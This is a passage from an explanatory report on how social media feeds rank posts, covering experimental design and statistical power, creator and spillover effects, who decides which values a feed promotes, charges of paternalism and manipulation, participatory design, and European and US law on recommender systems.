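| 0.03 SD | 17,400 per group | 8,900 | 3,300 |

Earlier surveys help most with stable attitudes, such as feelings about political parties. They help less with questions about the past week, which people may answer quite differently each time.

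A small average effect can also reflect a larger effect on a few people. If a ranking changes 10% of users by 0.3 SD and doesn't affect the rest, the average effect is 0.03 SD. Without an earlier survey, researchers would need 17,400 people per group to detect it among all users, but only about 175 if they studied just the affected 10%. They would have to name that group in advance, because comparing dozens of groups will usually produce a few differences by chance.

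Low power can also make significant results overstate the true effect. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI organized, an estimated fall in polarization had to be at least 0.024 SD to count as significant. If the true effect was 0.015 SD, the experiment had less than a one in four chance of detecting it, and any significant estimate would have been at least 60% too large. The actual estimate of 0.027 SD was barely above that threshold, so a repeat experiment may well find a smaller effect.

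### What experiments on individuals leave out

In most ranking experiments, a small random group gets the new feed and everyone else keeps the old one. The difference between the groups is a good estimate of the ranking's full effect only if one person's feed doesn't affect anyone else.

On a social network, changing one person's feed also affects what their friends see. Suppose Ana gets a calmer feed and starts sharing fewer insults, while her friend Ben is in the control group. Ben's feed becomes calmer too, so the difference between them shrinks and the experiment underestimates the benefit.

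Creators are a bigger problem because ordinary tests miss how they respond to ranking changes. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) gives two reasons: platforms can't easily assign creators to separate groups, and creators take time to adapt. The blog post *More on experimental equilibrium effects* (2023) applies a similar argument to chronological feeds. A few users switched to a chronological feed for several weeks still see posts by people who have spent years writing for the ranking, so these users' experience is a poor guide to a platform without ranking.

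Suppose a new ranking lowers polarization by 0.03 SD in a test on a few thousand users. If creators' response to a full launch shifts polarization by another 0.05 SD in either direction, the launch could lower polarization by 0.08 SD or raise it by 0.02 SD.

### Ways to measure effects better

A team can ask users about specific experiences instead of broad attitudes. Meta regularly surveyed Facebook and Instagram users about whether they had come across bullying, misinformation and other problems in the past week. In 2020, Instagram used an experience survey to compare users with a holdout group and found that recent changes had made bullying less severe, though no less common. A classifier that only counts bullying posts would have missed this. But some answers change almost automatically when a platform changes the feed. If it demotes nudity, for instance, fewer people will report seeing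 any, which confirms that the feed changed but doesn't show that people are better off.

Long holdouts can reveal effects that take months to appear or that reverse over time, as with YouTube's tabloid-style videos. But a company's holdout usually covers many changes at once, so it may not show which one caused an effect. Outside researchers gradually lose participants. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge received 16,823 responses to its first survey, 5,700 just before the election and 3,739 in January. Longer experiments also don't show how creators would adapt to a new ranking, because creators respond to the ranking that most users have.

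To avoid the wait, companies look for short-term measures that predict long-term outcomes. *PROXIMA* (2026) warns that such a measure can seem reliable overall but mislead for some groups. Suppose a new ranking raises everyone's satisfaction in the first week. Six months later, nine users in ten use the platform 1% more, but the tenth uses it 5% less. Average use is up by 0.4%, so early satisfaction correctly predicted the direction of the average change but was wrong for a tenth of users. A measure that worked under the old ranking may also stop predicting long-term results once a company optimizes for it, so the company needs to keep checking it against those results.

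Randomizing whole communities is the most direct way to include effects between users. If everyone in a town gets the same ranking, Ana and Ben are usually in the same group. But people in a town resemble one another, so each additional resident adds less information. With m participants per town and a share s of the variation in attitudes lying between towns, the required number of people grows by a factor of:

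1 + (m − 1) × s

If each town has 1,000 people and only 1% of the variance in the outcome lies between towns, randomizing towns takes about 11 times as many people as randomizing individuals. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD without an earlier survey would then take about 70 towns in each group. Data from before the experiment can greatly reduce this number. *CUPED on Steroids* (Pankratev and Arora, 2026) points out that such data are especially valuable when they explain differences between the randomized units, which here are towns.

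Randomizing by town would still not show how national politicians and newspapers adapt, because they write for readers in every town. To measure that, a platform would have to randomize by country or language, perhaps by introducing a new ranking to countries in random order. But with only about twenty countries, an effect would have to be large to be distinguishable from ordinary political changes.

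## Who decides which values a feed promotes

Even a perfect experiment could only show whether a ranking makes people kinder or better informed, so someone still has to decide whether a feed should promote those outcomes. The table shows who decided in each case and whose judgments then determined the scores.

| Case | Who chose the aim | Whose judgments determined the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and YouTube surveys | The company | A sample of users |
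| Twitter's anchor model | Researchers working with Twitter | Users, through their behavior |
| Community Notes | The company | Volunteer raters with opposing views |
| Hostility scores on X | Researchers | A language model following the researchers' rules |
| Language models on YouTube | Researchers | Language models following a written instruction |
| Value sliders | Researchers chose the list, users the weights | A language model |
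| News publishers | Editors | Editors, through their past selections |
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge | Competing teams, judges and organizers | Mostly classifiers and language models |

Users supplied clicks, ratings and survey answers, but only the sliders let them change what the ranking optimized for. Even with the sliders, researchers picked the 19 values and wrote the definitions that the language model applied. Community Notes raters determine which notes pass, but X chose the test, which requires agreement between raters with differing views.

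In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the organizers picked two of the five rankings, and academics judged the competition for the other three. The rankings made participants' reported experiences slightly worse. Participants had no say in the aims, which is normal in research, but a platform that adopted one of these rankings would apply a small group's choice to hundreds of millions of people.

### No ranking is neutral

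Supporters of positive value objectives often start from the fact that a feed has to put something first. Their argument has three premises:

1. A platform with more posts than anyone can read has to put some above others.
2. Any rule for doing so makes some values more visible than others.
3. If a platform can't avoid influencing which values people see, it should choose those values openly.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues write that engagement ranking favors enjoyment and novelty, and they consider it inadequate for a feed's values to be a by-product of maximizing clicks. Machidon (2025), in *Beyond Algorethics*, makes the stronger claim that recommenders shape people's preferences as well as reflect them.

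A critic can accept the first two premises and still reject the third. Any street plan leads pedestrians past some churches and not others, but this doesn't entitle a city council to design its streets to fill one church. Deliberate influence is also likely to be stronger than a side effect, because someone is working to increase it. An engineer assigned to raise trust in the government, for example, can test a hundred rankings and keep the one that raises it most.

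The critic's distinction weakens once a company knows about the side effect. A company that learns from its own research that its ranking amplifies hostile posts, and changes nothing, has also made a choice. However, this only gives the company a duty to measure its ranking's effects, publish them and answer for them. It doesn't follow that the company should promote a particular value, or any value at all. A company can also reduce its influence on readers instead of redirecting it, because some rankings are more neutral than others. A chronological feed, for example, favors people who post often, but nobody designed it to change readers' opinions.

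Machidon considers building ethical principles into algorithms, which the Vatican adviser Paolo Benanti calls "algorethics", necessary but inadequate, because a recommender reduces a person to measurable quantities whatever its aim. Even a score for caring does this. But predicted clicks are a cruder summary of a person, so the objection is not a reason to prefer them. It does support Machidon's call for regulation and education alongside better algorithms.

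### Is it paternalistic?

The case against promoting values often rests on respect for readers, who as adults are entitled to decide what to read. A platform that ranks informative posts above the ones a person would click on replaces that person's judgment with its own, for their own good. This requires a strong justification, which a platform rarely has.

Defenders reply that clicks are a poor guide to a person's judgment, as the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues found for political tweets. They argue that a feed that follows people's stated aims helps them resist their impulses, and is no more paternalistic than a friend who hides someone's cigarettes at their request.

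A feed can avoid paternalism by serving aims that people have stated, but nobody in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had asked for a less polarizing feed. Designers sometimes go further and appeal to what people would want if they were well informed and free of addiction. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that this requires an outside judgment. Someone has to decide what counts as full information and which choices addiction has distorted, and people's preferences can't settle either question. If a designer decides that nobody who thought clearly would want celebrity news, the feed is paternalistic again.

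Some value terms exist to benefit people other than the reader, so they aren't paternalistic. Demoting abuse aimed at a referee protects the referee, and an informed public benefits people who never open the app. Such terms need a different defense, that the benefit to others outweighs the loss to the reader. Experiments so far have found only small effects on attitudes, which makes this harder to argue when readers clearly dislike the result.

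Machidon also cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor's idea of "moral deskilling". Vallor argues that recommendations weaken people's ability to judge for themselves, much as automation made manual crafts decline. On this view, even a feed of balanced arguments could do harm, because its readers would get less practice at looking for opposing views. The comparison is plausible, but a measured loss of skill would be much better evidence.

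### Changing attitudes without people noticing

A ranking that aims to change what people feel about politics faces a more serious charge than paternalism:

1. It is manipulation to change people's attitudes by means they can't notice and weigh.
2. A ranking that moves hostile posts out of sight changes how people feel about the other party, usually without their noticing.
3. Manipulation wrongs people even if their new attitudes are better.

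The second premise has some support, since most participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues noticed no effect on their experience of X. As for the third, suppose a company secretly ranked posts to make voters like the better candidate more. Many people who agreed that this candidate was better would still object.

The best reply to the charge of manipulation is that readers still use their own judgment. They see real posts and react to them as usual. If a man's neighbors stop shouting about the other party and he comes to dislike it less, nobody has manipulated him. The team at the Center for Human-Compatible AI acknowledges that its rankings raise serious ethical and political questions. It says it wanted to make conflict more constructive, not to eliminate it or enforce consensus.

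Unlike the man's neighbors, a platform may be trying to change people's attitudes. Much depends on what the ranking optimizes. If it favors respectful posts, anyone can inspect that target and argue about it. If a company trains a ranking directly to lower people's polarization scores, the ranking may do so in any way that works, such as by making people bored with politics. Even in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which selected posts for their content, part of the change came from people feeling less warmly toward their own party.

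Consent is easier to obtain in an experiment than when a platform launches a new ranking. All participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge gave informed consent, the university's review board approved the study, and anyone could remove the extension. Participants didn't know which ranking they had, but this was temporary and for the sake of the measurement. When a platform changes everyone's feed, the only consent it has may be users' acceptance of its terms of service, which is much weaker.

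A platform could test whether its ranking is manipulative by giving two groups the same ranking and telling only one of them that it moves political insults down. If only the uninformed group warms to the other party, the method works by keeping people ignorant. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge can't be used to test this because it told none of its participants which ranking they had.

The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that people can switch off a ranking more easily than they can undo its effects. This is a reason to ask people before changing the ranking, since switching it off afterwards may be too late.

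### Why user choice doesn't settle it

If users choose the values their feed promotes, the charges of paternalism and manipulation seem to disappear. Nobody imposes a value on a person who picked it, and people know about an influence they asked for. On this view, platforms only need to build good controls.

There is a case for such controls because people have needs that a central rule can't anticipate. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which some users wanted to avoid unreliable posts, while others wanted to see what their relatives were reading so they could discuss it. Members of minority groups report that when they quote racist abuse to expose it, platforms treat their posts as hate speech.

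One user's choice can affect other people. Someone who asks for more posts mocking a religious group gives the writers of those posts a larger audience, and the people being mocked have no say. If a platform limits how far users can turn a value up or down, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest, someone has to set the limit.

Someone also has to choose the default settings, which matter more than the controls because few people ever change them. A company that offers sliders for 19 values has also limited its users to those 19.

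Individuals cannot secure other values on their own. Suppose a town of 1,000 people is about to vote on its budget. Each resident loses 1 unit of enjoyment by reading a dull article about the budget, but gains 0.01 units for every other resident who reads it, because the town makes better decisions. If everyone reads it, each person gains 999 × 0.01 − 1, or about 9 units. But residents gain nothing from their own reading, so someone who sets the sliders purely for personal benefit will set them to avoid the article. If everyone does this, they all miss out on the 9 units.

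Edelman and colleagues argue that people don't always reason so narrowly. Many consider what would happen if everyone did the same, and rule out choices that would then turn out badly. The wording of the question may matter a great deal. "What do you want in your feed?" prompts residents to think of their own enjoyment, while "What should everyone here see before the vote?" prompts them to think as members of the town. Sliders only let residents answer the first question, so a platform needs another way to ask the second.

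### Designing with the people affected

Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish "power to" act within a system from "power over" the system itself. Sliders give users only the first kind. Ekstrand and colleagues want designers to share power over the system's goals, design and evaluation with users, creators and others it affects. Their approach comes from participatory design, which began in Scandinavian labor movements as a way to give workers influence over workplace technology.

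They describe four levels of participation:

- **Consultation:** designers informally ask people for opinions.
- **Involvement:** people have more substantial chances to contribute to decisions.
- **Participation:** people guide the process and may help set the agenda.
- **Co-production:** people have an equal say in the goals and outcomes.

Facebook's surveys amount to consultation at most, because users answered questions the company had written and couldn't propose others. In full co-production, a group of users and creators would first discuss what people need, without assuming that a recommender is the answer. They and the engineers would then choose the ranking criteria, the data the system may use and the measures of success. The users and creators would have as much authority as the engineers to decide whether the test results justify a launch, and they would keep reviewing the system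 afterward.

The projects that Ekstrand and colleagues describe are much more modest. In one, employees of Kiva, a nonprofit that channels small loans from the public, expressed a wide range of ideas about fairness in interviews. In another, focus groups discussed designers' measures of fairness for social media and dating sites. The people whose content or profiles the sites recommend also tried to write their own measures. Schoolteachers said in interviews that search engines often led them to articles behind paywalls, but they wanted free texts that suited the curriculum and their students' reading level.

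These projects found needs that a team looking only at clicks might well have missed, which is a good reason to consult people early. The projects don't show that co-designed rankings work better, and Ekstrand and colleagues say that much of the work of adapting these methods remains.

Evaluation is especially hard to share with users. A user can judge whether a list looks varied, but can't tell, even from many lists, whether a system treats creators fairly. Participants may also disagree, and a company may reject changes that would cost it revenue. Critics call projects that only appear to share power "participation-washing." Ekstrand and colleagues expect the participatory approach to start with small systems, partly because no manageable group can represent the users of a global platform.

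### Juries and independent ranking providers

A platform could instead ask a random group of users to hear the arguments and decide for everyone. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention research on such community juries, including a study of how jury moderation affects polarization in American political communities. Moderation suits a jury because jurors can answer a yes-or-no question about a single post. To choose a ranking weight, they would need something concrete to compare, such as two versions of the same person's feed, one with a small bonus for respectful posts and one with a large bonus.

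The jury's size matters too. If 60% of users favor the large bonus and 40% the small one, a randomly chosen jury of 12 will start with a majority for the less popular option about 16% of the time and with a tie about 18% of the time. With a jury of 101, the less popular option will start with a majority only about 2% of the time. Jurors are meant to discuss the question and could change their minds, but a small jury's decision still depends a lot on who happens to be picked.

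With independent ranking providers, nobody would have to choose one set of values for everyone. Bluesky already lets users subscribe to different feed algorithms and moderation services, and tools such as Skyfeed and Graze let people create feeds for others. On Mastodon, another social network, people join servers with their own policies. A church, a trade union and a science magazine could each offer a ranking, and readers would pick one as they pick a newspaper. Choosing a provider takes less effort than setting 19 sliders, and each provider has a reputation to protect.

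Providers are useful only if they have access to enough posts. In the slider experiments, a user who asked for more posts about achievement got none if X's feed contained none. The platform also chooses the default provider, and residents of a town who use different providers no longer see the same top posts.

A provider funded by advertising will be tempted to rank by engagement too. Edelman and colleagues propose another source of income, though not specifically for feeds. Intermediaries would bargain on behalf of large groups of consumers and pay companies according to how much the companies improve those consumers' lives, judged by the consumers' own values. This would reward companies for the right thing if the improvement could be measured. But ranking changes rarely have a detectable effect on well-being, so the payments would depend mostly on noise or on a proxy that companies could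 game.

### Describing values more fully

A panel that agrees on a value still has to describe it in a form that software can use. Edelman and colleagues argue that the usual forms lose too much information. A person's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for the recommender, daily active users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market. A list of preferences records that someone chose one thing over another, but not whether they chose it out of conviction, habit or social pressure.

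People can express more in written statements, but they often write slogans. "Family values" may signal loyalty to a political side or stand for a detailed view about the care of children. The phrase alone doesn't show which meaning is intended, so different models may interpret it differently, just as three models produced different YouTube lists from the same instruction.

Edelman and colleagues therefore propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions that can record why something matters and how it relates to other values. The structure limits what counts as a value without determining which values are right, much as grammar limits what counts as a sentence. In one model, a criterion counts as a value only if people use it when making choices and it isn't merely a means to something else, so acquiring wealth usually wouldn't count.

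The main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues tested on questions about how ChatGPT should behave. One question concerned a Christian girl considering an abortion. A language model interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some people who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" came to focus on whether the girl had a chance to consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether moving from one such value to another would make someone wiser in that situation. An algorithm combined these judgments into a graph and used it to find the values the group considered wisest.

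In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value did not win. A similar interview about feeds might show that someone who asks for "less woke nonsense" mostly wants people to be able to ask awkward questions without being ridiculed, which many of their opponents may want too.

However, the method deliberately filters out ideological statements, and a person who believes that scripture settles the matter could reasonably complain that the interview replaced their view with a milder one. The language model that conducts the interview may also steer people. High approval doesn't show that the chosen values would produce a better feed, and a platform would still need labels that measure them. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

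### What the law requires and forbids

European law regulates how platforms rank without telling most of them what to rank for. Public broadcasters, with their legal duties of universality and diversity, are an exception. The main law is the Digital Services Act, which came into full effect on 17 February 2024, according to Pinsent Masons' *Recommender systems*. Verfassungsblog (2023) outlines its rules on recommenders:

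- Article 27 requires all online platforms to give users basic information about their recommender systems.
- Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks from the design of their recommenders.
- Article 38 requires the same companies to offer at least one version of their recommender that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about a person.

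Regulators can also demand an explanation of a recommender's design, logic and testing, as the law firm Freshfields notes. They could therefore ask why a company gives new authors a bonus, a reason outsiders can't learn from published code.

The systemic risks include threats to public discourse and mental health, so the law gives companies some reason to consider these values. But Machidon observes that current rules mostly concern transparency and risk assessment and don't require companies to restructure how they pursue engagement. A feed without profiling could still show everyone the most-clicked posts, or it could rank posts by a quality or bridging score that is the same for every reader.

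On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act aimed at unfair commercial practices online (European Commission, *Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). Article 10 would prohibit businesses from running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). For widespread violations, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The act would also add an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

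The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions on it. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes many of the proposal's ideas but questions its scope and coherence. Because the proposal is a consumer law, it may not cover a ranking that changes how people feel about a political party but not what they buy. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) objects that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. This objection applies to an off switch if the addictive features are on by default, since most people may never use the switch.

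In the United States, the Constitution limits what governments can demand of a feed. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned laws that Florida and Texas passed in 2021. The Texas law prohibited large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts because they had not examined everything the laws covered. But it said that Texas was unlikely to succeed in enforcing its law against main feeds such as Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

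The Court compared these feeds to a newspaper, which a state can't force to print a politician's reply, and to a parade, whose organizers can't be made to admit a group whose message they reject. Texas wanted to correct the mix of viewpoints on the platforms, and the Court held that a state may not interfere with private speech to promote "its own vision of ideological balance". A law that ordered Facebook to show equal shares of left-wing and right-wing posts would therefore probably fail, and a law requiring bridging would face a similar objection. Platforms may still adopt either aim themselves.

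The Court did not address algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online", according to Hogan Lovells' *Online speech showdown*. The digital rights group EFF notes that the protection the Court recognized covers curation that follows a company's own rules or standards. A platform that openly promotes constructive posts may therefore have a stronger claim to protection than one that only maximizes predicted clicks.

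Illinois has relied on this gap in a lawsuit against TikTok, arguing that the app's recommender isn't expressive because it aims only at engagement. A commentary in Harvard's JOLT Digest agrees that the suit should go ahead if the state's description of the algorithm is true. Such descriptions can be hard to apply. For example, X's formula adds up predictions of what users will do, but X chose the weight on each prediction, and a court would have to decide whether that choice is an editorial judgment.
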